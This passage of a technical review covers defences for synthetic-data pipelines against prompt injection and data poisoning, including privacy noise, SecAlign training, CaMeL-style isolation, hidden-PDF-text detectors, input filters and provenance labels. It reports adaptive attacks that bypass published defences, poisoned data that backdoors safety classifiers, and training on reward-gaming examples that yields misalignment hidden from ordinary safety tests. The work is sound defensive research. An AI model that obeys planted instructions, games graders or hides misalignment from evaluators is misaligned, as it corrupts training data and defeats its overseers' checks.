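| URANIA, ε = 50 | 100% | 71% | 58% | 65% |
| URANIA, ε = 25 | 51% | 15% | 35% | 48% |

At an ε of 25, the formal limit lets one record make an outcome about 72 billion times as likely, which is no limit in practice. The noise still helped because it sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary, so the attacker could no longer trust the summary. At an ε of 50, the attack on Qwen was as reliable as before. Peter Kairouz, a Google researcher, is an author of both the attack and URANIA, so a test by a team unconnected to either would be useful.

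### The cost in usefulness

Adding more noise makes URANIA's summaries less detailed. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in the summaries. Coverage was 91% with no noise, 72% at their weakest privacy setting (a total ε of about 17, adding up the values for each stage) and 8% at their strongest (a total ε of about 5). The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

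URANIA did better on other measures of quality. When a model compared the two systems' summaries of a conversation, it chose URANIA's in 62% to 70% of cases. But both systems' summaries were poor, averaging less than 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately.

The loss of topics probably matters most for safety work. A method that hides the influence of any single conversation also tends to hide things that only a few people do, which may include the early stages of a new form of misuse.

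Larger datasets make the trade-off easier, because the same amount of noise matters less when a cluster contains thousands of conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used URANIA to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating or editing images. It kept the total ε at or below 0.04 and still obtained roughly 800 clusters. Random sampling probably helped too, since a conversation outside the sample can't affect the result. The noise still prevented precise comparisons of the language people used in different categories.

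### Many records from one person

The limit in these studies applies to one conversation, but people often have many. If a person contributes *k* conversations and δ is zero, the limit for all of them together is *k* × ε. At the ε of 0.04 in the Gemini study, the effect grows quickly:

| Conversations from one person | Combined ε | Most that they can multiply the chance of an outcome |
|---|---|---|
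| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 4 | 55 |

Someone who edits a few family photos remains well protected, but the guarantee is much weaker for someone who returns to the same private subject every day. That person's conversations are also more likely to share keywords. Liu and colleagues leave protecting a person's whole history as an open problem. The Cliopatra tests didn't cover this, because each synthetic patient had only one conversation.

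Differential privacy protects a patient's single chat no matter how many others an attacker plants around it, but it doesn't protect the study from those planted chats. By the same arithmetic, a thousand of them have a combined ε of 40, which is too large for the formal limit to restrict their effect on the result. If they form their own cluster, URANIA will count it, add a little noise and report it as something that users do.

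## Isolation of the model that reads untrusted text

Isolation means limiting what untrusted text can make a model do or pass on. URANIA, for example, lets the model that reads conversations choose only a few keywords for each conversation. Developers can also mark the untrusted text in a model's prompt, or train the model to ignore instructions in that text.

Researchers designed most of these methods for agents, where the main danger is an action, such as sending a private file to a stranger. A generator may have no tools, and the danger is the text it writes. A method that protects an agent well may therefore do little for a data pipeline.

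### Marking the text

A developer can put markers around a web page and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. Spotlighting is a well-known version of this method. Sandwiching repeats the developer's task after the data, so that the last instruction in the prompt comes from the developer. Both methods add little computation and require no training.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools and encounter planted instructions. With GPT-4o, sandwiching reduced the attacks' success rate from 43% to 20%. When there was no attack, the model completed only one fewer of the 97 tasks with sandwiching than without it.

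In the harder tests of *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which has 60 longer tasks and 560 attack cases, neither spotlighting nor sandwiching gave effective protection. Markers work only if the model relies on them, and the models that Ye and colleagues tested relied more on a passage's style than on the tags around it.

### Training the model to respect the boundary

StruQ gives untrusted data its own message type, then fine-tunes the model to respond only to the user's message. The instruction hierarchy extends this to several ranks, as Chang, Li and colleagues explain in *Know Thy Enemy* (2026). It trains the model to prioritize instructions by source, such as the developer, the user or a tool.

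SecAlign trains on pairs of good and bad responses:

1. Start with an ordinary task that has an instruction and some data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish.
2. Insert the instruction from an unrelated task into the data.
3. Write a preferred response, which does the original task and ignores the insertion.
4. Write a rejected response, which follows the insertion.
5. Use DPO to train the model to favour the preferred response.

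For each example, DPO minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives a response, p₀ is the original model's probability, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely than it was originally and the rejected one less likely. The preferred response still uses the rest of the data faithfully, so this training doesn't teach the model to doubt claims it reads.

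Chen and colleagues found that models trained with SecAlign learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, even a genuine one from the user, because SecAlign usually put the inserted instruction at the end of the data. Their improved version, Meta SecAlign, puts about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning. It also uses the original model's own answers as training responses, whereas SecAlign used answers from an outdated model.

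The table compares the two methods on Llama 3.3 70B, with two commercial models for reference. SEP is a benchmark of about 9,000 ordinary text tasks, each with an unrelated instruction hidden in the data.

| Model | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that worked | SEP attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama with SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% | 12.4% |
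| Llama with Meta SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 0.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 2.3% | 74.6% |

The rise to 84.5% seems specific to this Llama model. After the same training, three other models' completion rates on AgentDojo tasks fell by one or two points. The Llama model's scores on the other usefulness tests fell by at most 2.7 points.

SEP is probably a better guide to data generation than AgentDojo, because a generator turns text into text and rarely calls tools. GPT-5 followed almost no injections on AgentDojo but about half of them on SEP. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since an SEP attack counted as successful if any of six versions worked. Still, the gap suggests that a model's resistance to injections as an agent is a poor guide to its resistance as a generator. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

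Chen and colleagues also compared three undefended Llama models and found that the most capable was the most vulnerable. Developers want a generator that follows instructions well, but a model with that skill may also be more vulnerable.

With InstruCoT, Chang and colleagues instead trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to list every instruction in the prompt, decide whether each one conflicts with the developer's standing instructions, and only then answer. On average, the models resisted 92.5% of attempts to change their behaviour, 98.0% of attempts to extract private information and 90.9% of attempts to obtain harmful content, with no loss of quality in the researchers' tests. Judging an instruction by its content could help when the data is meant to contain instructions. However, the written analysis lengthens every answer, and a data pipeline would have to remove it before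 training.

### A test in the Rapid Response pipeline

Huang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for data generation. They replaced the generator in their copy of Rapid Response with Meta SecAlign 70B and repeated the attack that had made the classifier flag harmless questions about professional law. The false alarm rate on those questions fell from 98% to 0% because the new generator did not follow the planted instructions.

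The researchers used fixed, handwritten templates for their injections, and they warn that an attacker who adapted to the defence could do much better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

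Meta SecAlign has this weakness too. When Chen and colleagues used the model's weights to search for effective attack wording, attacks succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 98% for the undefended model. The weights are public, so an attacker who knew a developer used this generator could run the same search.

Part of the improvement in the law test may also come from the change of model family, because the test replaced Gemini models with one based on Llama. Running the attack on an undefended Llama 3.3 70B would settle this. The test also covered only an attack that requires the generator to obey. Meta SecAlign would presumably still copy a name that appears in a jailbreak, though copied names had a weaker effect on the classifier.

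### When the data consists of instructions

A model trained to ignore instructions in data may be a worse generator when the data consists of instructions. Fine-tuning datasets contain many instructions, and a generator may have to rephrase a user's request or make it harder. SecAlign's collapse on AgentDojo shows that defensive training can make a model ignore instructions it needs.

Chen and colleagues tested a simple version of this job. They gave the models 804 imperative sentences as data and asked for a clearer, more concise version of each. Defensive training raised the share of correct rewrites from 19.8% for the undefended model to 78.9% for Meta SecAlign, presumably because the undefended model often followed the sentence instead of rewriting it.

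However, Meta SecAlign still failed on about a fifth of the sentences, even though rewriting one sentence is easy. Writing a good variant of a jailbreak is harder. Huang and colleagues expect that a specialised paraphrasing model might resist injection better than a leading general model but would probably write worse variants. That concern may not fully apply to Meta SecAlign, which is a general model. But its base model dates from 2024, so a developer who switched to it from a current model would probably still lose quality.

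Some generators have to follow the instructions in an untrusted prompt, as when NVIDIA had GLM-5 respond to prompts from chatbot users. The developer must then put the prompt in the user's message, because a model trained to ignore instructions in the data would ignore it there. The training therefore doesn't protect against the prompt itself. It could protect against a web page that the user pasted in, but only if the pipeline separated the page from the request, and ordinary chats don't separate the two.

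Agents have a similar problem. Li and colleagues point out that many instructions in outside text are helpful, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. A coding agent gets its task from the bug report, so it can't ignore every request in the report.

Developers can adjust the strength of Meta SecAlign's defense when they run the model, without retraining it. They could weaken the defense for tasks it interferes with, but more injections would then succeed.

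### Limiting what the reading model can affect

Developers can also assume that the model will sometimes obey, and limit the consequences. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe several ways to do this for agents. Their principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Four restrictions recur in their designs:

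- Each document gets its own copy of the model. If the task is to find invoices, one copy reads each file and reports whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself counted as one, but it can't affect the treatment of other files.
- The reading model has no tools or credentials, so it can only process text.
- The reading model's output has to fit a fixed field, such as a number, a yes or no, or a category from a list. Ordinary software can check this, and the field has no room for an instruction to the next model.
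- A separate planning model decides what to do and never sees the untrusted text. It can tell the software to put the reading model's output into an email, for example, without seeing that output.

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed pairing a planning model with one that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, a 2025 system, extends the idea. Its planning model writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python before any model reads outside text. Software then checks where the data in each tool call came from (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). It could, for example, refuse to send a private file to an address that came from an untrusted email.

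According to Li and colleagues, CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while remaining useful. But only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. CaMeL was far less useful on AgentDyn, where every task requires this.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model had no access to the screen, so its programs had to allow for what might appear there. They averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

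Checks on the origin of data can also reduce the number of tasks a system completes. *SPA* (2026) tests a system that also plans before it reads. Without such checks, only four attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Adding them stopped all four but reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. About half of the attempts ended because a check rejected the plan, typically for using untrusted text as an input to a more trusted tool.

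Most of these drawbacks would not affect a generator that rewrites a page in one step, because it has no plan to change. They matter more for search and coding agents whose recorded work becomes training data. A search agent has to choose its next query based on what it has just read. If it planned every query in advance, a model trained on its recordings would learn to do the same.

### When the text is the product

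Foerster and colleagues distinguish between control flow, the sequence of actions, and data flow, the information that passes through them. A separate planning model protects control flow. To attack data flow, the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advert. The program already contained a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent could click on the advert without departing from its plan.

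This distinction resembles the one between obeying an instruction and passing on a claim. In data generation, the data flow is the product, and it goes into a training set. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reads untrusted text but has no tools can still write whatever an attacker wants, including further injections. Blocking a generator's access to tools and the network therefore doesn't stop an attacker from planting a claim or replacing an example.

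Checks on origin don't solve this problem. If the software treated the training set as a protected destination, it would have to reject every example that a generator wrote from a web page, because all of them derive from untrusted text. If it made an exception for generated examples, the check would have no effect.

Formal proofs of security can miss the same harm. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a proof assistant to show that injections cannot leak anything the agent would not have disclosed anyway, provided that software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single tool call.

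In this framework, separating planning from reading means that an injection can only corrupt an answer. That is a large improvement for an email assistant, but for an exam generator, the answers are the output the developer wants. The definition of security covers only leaks, so a generator could satisfy it while poisoning a dataset with false answer keys.

Withdrawing tools can also leave failed calls in training data. In Dongol's framework, the model can still attempt a forbidden call, and the software denies it. If a developer records a teacher agent to train a student, as in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment, the failed attempt becomes part of the training example. The developer would have to discard the recording as well as block the call.

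Fixed output fields are more useful in data pipelines, but only for models whose output is naturally small, such as page raters and judges that give only a score. A developer can't restrict a critic or a rewriting model this way, because its job is to write free text.

### The exam-question generator

The table shows how each method would apply to the generator that writes exam questions from web pages, including the page with the planted sentence about water filters. None of these studies tested such a generator, so the entries are inferences from how the methods work and from the results above.

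| Method | Prevents slanted or replaced questions | Prevents the false claim about lead | Protects questions from other pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers around the page | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Training to ignore instructions in data | Usually, against familiar attacks | No | Usually, against familiar attacks |
| One page per prompt | No | No | Yes |
| No tools or network access | No | No | No |
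| Fixed fields for questions and answers | Only changes of format | No | No |
| A planning model that sets the types of question | Partly | No | No |

Putting ten pages in one prompt can save money, but an instruction on the water-filter page could then spoil fifty questions instead of five. Giving each page its own prompt prevents the instruction from affecting the other pages' questions. This doesn't require a different model, but the developer loses questions that draw on several pages.

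An exam generator doesn't need tools, so removing them doesn't limit it. Removing them may stop an injection from stealing the developer's credentials, but it doesn't stop an injection from making the generator write a bad question.

Before any model reads the page, a planning model could choose the type of each question, such as a definition, a number or a cause. That would make it harder for an attacker to turn all five into questions about which filter to buy. But the reading model would still write the questions and the answer key, and the attacker could influence both. The plan would also suit some pages badly, because the planning model wouldn't have read them.

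None of the methods in the table keeps the false claim out of the answer key, and marking and training may even help it get through. Both lead the generator to ignore the request to favour a manufacturer but treat the rest of the page as ordinary source material, so the claim would appear in an otherwise normal question.

One of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' designs could help with false claims. Separate copies of a model read the documents, and ordinary software combines their outputs so that a few corrupted ones can't change the result. A developer could have each copy answer the same question about lead from a different page, and keep the answer only if most copies agreed. The developer would lose every fact that appears on just one page, and an attacker could respond by planting the false claim on more pages.

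## Filtering of inputs and outputs

Filtering means detecting and removing suspect text from a model's input before the model reads it, or from its output before the developer uses it. Unlike isolation, it is meant to stop planted text or its effects from getting through at all.

A developer can filter the raw document, the text just before a model reads it, and the model's output before training. Suppose the planted sentence about water filters is in white letters on a white background. A filter on the raw document can detect the colour, but text extraction discards it, and the sentence then looks like any other.

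A filter on the extracted text checks the exact words the generator will receive. It can also use the developer's prompt to check whether each sentence is relevant to the task. A filter on the output can detect a problem even if both earlier filters missed the sentence, for example when all five exam questions are about which filter to buy.

### Hidden text in documents

PDF files are a particular problem because displaying a page and extracting its text are separate processes. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) explains that a viewer draws each character from a font, while an extraction program can look up the same character in a table that may not match what is drawn. An author can also attach replacement text that never appears on the page. These features support searching, copying and accessibility, so a mismatch doesn't prove anyone meant to deceive.

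There are many other ways to hide text, such as tiny type, text beneath an image, text beyond the edge of the page, and fonts that draw every letter as a blank. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that doesn't need to know which one an attacker used. It works in four steps:

1. Extract the text in blocks and look for passages similar to ten phrases typical of hidden prompts.
2. For each match, make an image of the part of the page where the block should appear.
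3. Run optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from images, on that part.
4. Report any suspicious words that are in the extracted text but not in the image.

PhantomLint detected the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that contained one, most of them CVs and research papers. It raised three false alarms among 3,257 papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference, all caused by OCR errors. The detection rate is probably inflated, because Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching the web for typical phrases, and PhantomLint looks for similar phrases. The tool would also miss hidden text that only makes a false claim.

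The tool took about 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop, so a million papers would take one laptop more than two years. Speed already affects how people build datasets. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) reports extracting text directly from PDFs, mainly because this was much faster than OCR, despite known encoding errors in some files. *OCRia-nano-1* (2026) describes a compromise in which software runs OCR only on pages that need it, including those with invisible or garbled text.

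Some training pipelines compare the extracted text of every page with its OCR text. The pipeline in *Closing Cost-Quality Gap in Document VLMs* (2026) discards documents where the two don't match closely enough, which removed 60% of the material. This filter is meant to remove badly scanned documents, but it could also catch a page with a lot of hidden text. One hidden sentence on a full page would probably change the match too little for the filter to discard the document.

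Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, measured how much worse a detector performs when it receives only extracted text. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a small classifier that read only the text, caught 25% of the injected files in the test set. A detector that also used the file's structure, such as the position of the text and the commands for drawing it, caught 971 of 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean files.

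Detectors that used structure alone did much worse than the combined one, so the wording still mattered. Another model, which used only word frequencies, scored perfectly, but it relied partly on marker phrases that the researchers' own software had put in the files. Shortcuts like this can easily raise scores on an artificial benchmark. The combined detector also failed on a type of attack absent from its training, in which the message was spelled out as an acrostic. It ranked the injected file above its clean counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim that their results apply to real documents or to attackers who adapt.

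Checks for hidden text miss attacks placed in visible text, such as a malicious comment under a news article or a false claim in the article itself.

### Removing instructions from a model's input

DataFilter, developed by Wang and colleagues, removes injected instructions from untrusted data before it reaches the main model. The filter is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that receives the developer's prompt and the data, then writes out the data without the injection.

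To train the filter, the researchers took 19,000 ordinary tasks and inserted an instruction from another task into each one's data. The correct output was the original data. They also included examples with no injection so that the filter would learn to leave clean text unchanged. Early versions tended to add an invented ending after deleting something, so the researchers cut some texts off partway through and trained the filter to stop where the text stopped.

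DataFilter reduced the success rate of attacks from over 40% to 2.2%, averaged over three benchmarks, while the protected models lost about 1% of their usefulness. Attacks that addressed the filter directly to make it pass the instruction on succeeded no more than 1% of the time. But when a strong language model repeatedly revised the attacks against the whole system, 83% succeeded, compared with 100% without a defence. Some of the successful injections looked like necessary steps in the user's task.

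DataFilter added less than $0.0005 per task, which is small next to the cost of the commercial models in the test. The added cost would matter more in a pipeline that rewrites trillions of tokens with a small generator, because the filter must write out each page before the generator can start. Wang and colleagues also found that DataFilter performs poorly when the developer's prompt is very long. A developer whose generator has pages of instructions would need to give the filter a short version of them.

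Known-answer detection, described in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025), only decides whether a text is safe. The developer tells a separate model to repeat a secret random string and ignore the text that follows, then adds the untrusted text. If the model repeats the string, the developer treats the text as clean. If it doesn't, something in the text has probably distracted it, and the developer rejects the text.

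DataSentinel improves on this by training the test model to be especially easy to distract, and its paper reported near-perfect accuracy. Wang and colleagues got much worse results when they ran it on AgentDojo. With no attack present, GPT-4o completed 81.4% of tasks without DataSentinel and 36.6% with it, because the detector raised many false alarms. The most effective attack still worked 36.6% of the time, down from 42.5%. Choudhary and colleagues found that an attacker who knows about the method can write injections that pass the test and still affect the main model.

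Neither method is designed to stop the false claim about lead, which contains no instruction.

### A detector in the Rapid Response pipeline

Huang and colleagues tested a detector in their copy of Rapid Response. Before the generator read each collected jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite checked it for an injection and tried to remove any it found. The detector flagged 3.8% of clean jailbreaks and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones. Its miss rate was higher when the attacker targeted coding prompts (24.1%) or multiple-choice questions (18.5%).

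When the detector caught a poisoned jailbreak, its cleaning deleted everything in 35% of cases and left parts of the injection's structure behind in another 56%. Only about 9% of the caught jailbreaks could have been cleaned properly, so a developer would do better to discard whatever the detector flags.

That would be a good trade in this pipeline. About two of the attacker's 18 altered jailbreaks would get through, producing six or seven training examples instead of 60. The developer would lose about 34 of the other 882 jailbreaks. To get back to 60 examples, the attacker would have to alter about 175 jailbreaks, which would be much harder to do unnoticed.

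### One hundred poisoned documents in a million

The same error rates have different consequences when poison is rare. Suppose that a developer has a million documents, 100 of them poisoned:

- False alarms: 999,900 × 3.8% ≈ 38,000
- Poisoned documents caught: 100 × 89.7% ≈ 90
- Poisoned documents missed: 100 × 10.3% ≈ 10

About one flagged document in 425 is poisoned. A person who spent a minute on each flagged document would need around 635 hours to find the 90 poisoned ones. The table applies the same calculation to the two PDF detectors, using the error rates from their own tests.

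| Detector | False alarms | Poisoned documents missed | Flagged documents for each poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for jailbreaks (Huang and colleagues) | 38,000 | 10 | 425 |
| Text and structure of PDFs (Thienpreecha and Subramanian) | 40,100 | Fewer than 1 | 400 |
| Hidden prompts in documents (Murray) | 920 | 0 | 10 |

The rows don't show which detector is best, because each test used different documents and attacks. The false-alarm rate measured on jailbreaks is probably higher than the rate on ordinary web pages would be, because a jailbreak already looks much like an injection even when it doesn't contain one.

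Discarding all the flagged documents takes no human time and removes 3.8% of the data, far less than ordinary quality filters remove. If the developer relied on the detector's cleaning instead, about 50 of the 90 documents it caught would return to the dataset with remnants of the injection, in addition to the 10 it missed.

Ten missed documents are far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor in pretraining, but they could be enough for some attacks on fine-tuning. At this miss rate, an attacker would have to supply about 2,400 documents to get 250 through, roughly ten times as many as without the filter, unless the attacker found wording that passes more often.

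### Text that is meant to contain instructions

Filters are most likely to raise false alarms on documents that legitimately contain instructions, and discarding those documents would leave gaps in what the trained model learns.

Wang and colleagues trained a version of their filter that didn't receive the developer's prompt. It stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones. With the prompt, the filter could keep instructions relevant to the task.

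That solution suits an assistant with a narrow task better than a generator. If the task is to rewrite a whole page, everything on the page is relevant, including a planted sentence. The filter must then use other clues, and how well these work depends on the kind of text.

Filters can distinguish recipes from injections fairly easily by checking who the instructions are for. A recipe contains instructions for a cook, such as chopping onions, while an injection usually contains instructions for a model to change its output.

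Security articles are harder to filter because they often quote real injections, which are addressed to models. Murray points out that his own paper is full of them. A detector that reads only the text can't tell whether such a prompt was visible on the page. PhantomLint can, and it correctly flagged none of the six test documents that contained visible prompts. A filter that also checks visible text would have to recognise when an article is describing an attack, and an attacker could exploit this by presenting a real injection as a quotation.

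Every example in an instruction dataset contains a request that the developer wants the model to learn from. An attacker's request for a story that praises a manufacturer may look exactly like a customer's. A filter can still remove requests for harmful content or examples in the wrong format, but the text alone may not show that an example is part of an attack. To recognize the attack, the developer would need to know who submitted the example and what else they submitted.

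### Screening what the generator wrote

Rules are the simplest way to screen outputs. A rule for the exam generator could require five questions, each with four options and one correct answer. Ordinary software can check this quickly, and it doesn't follow instructions planted in the text. The rule would reject a poem that the model wrote because of planted text, but it would accept five correctly formatted questions about which filter to buy.

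A classifier can catch problems that are hard to define in a rule, such as advertising, but it depends on its training examples, which attackers can also target. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that the same small number of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor in a safety classifier regardless of the size of its training set.

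A judge model that compares the output with the source page and the prompt might detect that nothing on the page supports the answer to a question about the best filter to buy. But giving the judge the page exposes it to the same planted sentence that the generator read, and it would also find that the page supports the false claim about lead. A judge without the page could check the claim against information from its training, but it might then reject true claims that its training didn't cover.

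Each of these filters can miss things even when it works as designed. The auditing model in the Cliopatra tests approved every summary that leaked a diagnosis. Paraphrases can also carry a generator's traits without any visible sign. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that data written to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production could still make a small research model misaligned.

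### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Developers usually screen examples or batches separately and then combine the ones that pass. This assumes that harmless data stays harmless when they add more clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found cases where this assumption is wrong.

In the main experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. A rule-based filter kept only correctly formatted lists of whole numbers, so the data contained no German. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, it never answered ordinary questions in German, even if the user was called Michael.

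They then added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for users with other names or no name. The new student answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Longer training doesn't explain the change, because a student trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps gave no German answers. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists raised the rate to 4% at most.

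With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of them were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of telling two causes apart. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the trait. Training tends to link the trait to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. A simple formula describes the idea:

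L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

L is the share of the trait that the student shows when the name appears, nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, and n꜀ is the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0, when the clean data is unlike the poisoned data, to 1, when it covers the same task without the name. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively, and c is much larger than a.

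The researchers illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% with no clean data, 63% with 5,000 matching clean examples and 76% with 100,000. L stays at 3% with any amount of unrelated clean data. They chose the constants to show the shape of the curve, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% isn't evidence for the theory.

Their other tests broadly fit the explanation. The German answers disappeared when they removed the names from all the prompts or replaced the clean lists with general instruction data. The effect also needed at least about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones.

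This helps reconcile the result with the earlier experiments on hidden preferences, where clean data weakened the effect. The poison in this study had a distinguishing feature that the clean data lacked. When poison has no such feature, clean examples only contradict it.

The effect extends beyond hidden traits in numbers. The researchers also trained models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and the answer was an outdated name. At most 10% of the models' answers to Michael then sounded as if they came from the 19th century. After they added 20,000 examples with modern bird names, the figure rose to 72% for one model and 77% for another, though the judge that counted these answers was lenient.

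A third experiment, closer to a real safety problem, used poisoned examples of a model gaming the grading of small tasks, under a standing instruction that passing the grader was all that mattered. Training on these examples alone produced misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. The rate rose to 15.7% when four-fifths of the examples were clean answers to similar tasks. The model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time under a normal instruction, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the change. Replacing the clean answers with Alpaca, a common instruction dataset, gave a rate of 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems gave 6.0%.

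Training on clean data can also hide bad behaviour that a model has already learned. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples. The model then passed a standard test for misalignment, but it still gave misaligned answers to two of the test's eight questions when the prompt resembled its earlier coding tasks.

The models in the dilution study had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves. Nearly all the experiments used LoRA, and the German effect disappeared with a different training algorithm. The study therefore doesn't show how often this happens by accident. Clarke and colleagues think it could happen when a developer trains one student on the outputs of several specialised teachers, as NVIDIA does. If the law teacher had an unwanted trait, the other teachers' outputs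 would provide the clean contrasting data, and the student might show the trait only on legal questions.

To test a suspicious batch, a developer should therefore train a small model on the batch together with the data it will join, then test the model with prompts that share the batch's distinguishing features. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing those features, such as a template that only one source uses or a tag that names the generator, before mixing the data, but they haven't tested whether this works.

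## Provenance records and limits on each source's influence

Filters assess a text's content, while provenance records track where each training example came from and which models and prompts produced it. These records can therefore show who could have written a text, when it appeared and how many other examples share its source.

### A record for one exam question

Take the exam question that names a manufacturer whose filters supposedly remove all lead from tap water. Suppose that the planted sentence was a reader's comment. A full record for the question might contain these entries:

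| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source text | The page's address, the passage used and a hash of that passage |
| Author class | Anonymous commenter |
| Capture date | 14 March 2026 |
| Generator | The model's name and exact version |
| Prompt | The full prompt, including any other pages or sample questions in it |
| Later steps | A paraphrase and a judge's score, each with its own model, version and prompt |

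A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing a single character changes the code. The author class is the kind of person who could have written the passage, such as the site's owner, a registered editor or an anonymous visitor. A developer rarely knows who a commenter was, but can often find out whether the site required an account.

*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) uses "provenance" for the origin of data and "lineage" for later changes to it, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats lineage as part of provenance. Records of generated data need to cover both origin and changes, because the source web page alone doesn't show what the generator did with it. Records made during generation can't include a synthetic example's later effect on a model, which *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), an audit of synthetic speech data, treats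 as a second history.

### A signature on a false claim

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends keeping provenance records in a database that allows additions but no silent changes. The curator signs the original data cryptographically, and anyone who revises it signs the revision. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and stops if the check fails.

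This protects data against tampering after someone has signed it. If the false claim about lead was already in the dataset, the signature protects the claim too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes the more general point that authentication establishes where something came from, not whether it is safe or correct.

A hash can show that a file has changed since the hash was made, but not that the file was already poisoned. In the expired-domain attack, someone replaces files that a dataset only links to. If the curator hashed the original files when compiling the list, the downloader can detect the swap and discard the new files. Another attack edits Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot includes the edit before anyone reverts it. A hash of that snapshot would still match, because the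 edit was already there when the hash was made. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It suggests randomising the order in which pages are copied, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them.

Ordinary crawled pages have no trusted original to hash, so the NSA suggests accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites. It advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it for now, but few developers of large models could follow that advice.

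### A label that follows the text

A developer can turn the author class into a trust label and pass it along with the text. The idea comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents at Microsoft. Their system, FIDES, labels every piece of data, and the basic rule for combining labels is simple:

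trust in an output = the lowest trust in any of its inputs

Suppose a generator writes five questions about lead in drinking water, using an encyclopedia passage and a reader's comment. The developer's prompts have trust level 2, the encyclopedia has level 1 because editors review changes, and the comment has level 0.

| Step | Trust in the inputs | Trust in the output |
|---|---|---|
| The generator reads the passage and the comment together | 2, 1, 0 | 0 for all five questions |
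| The generator reads only the passage and writes four questions | 2, 1 | 1 for each |
| The generator reads only the comment and writes one question | 2, 0 | 0 |
| A judge compares the separately written questions in one prompt | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 for every score |
| A judge scores each of them in its own prompt | 2, 1 or 2, 0 | 1 for four scores, 0 for one |

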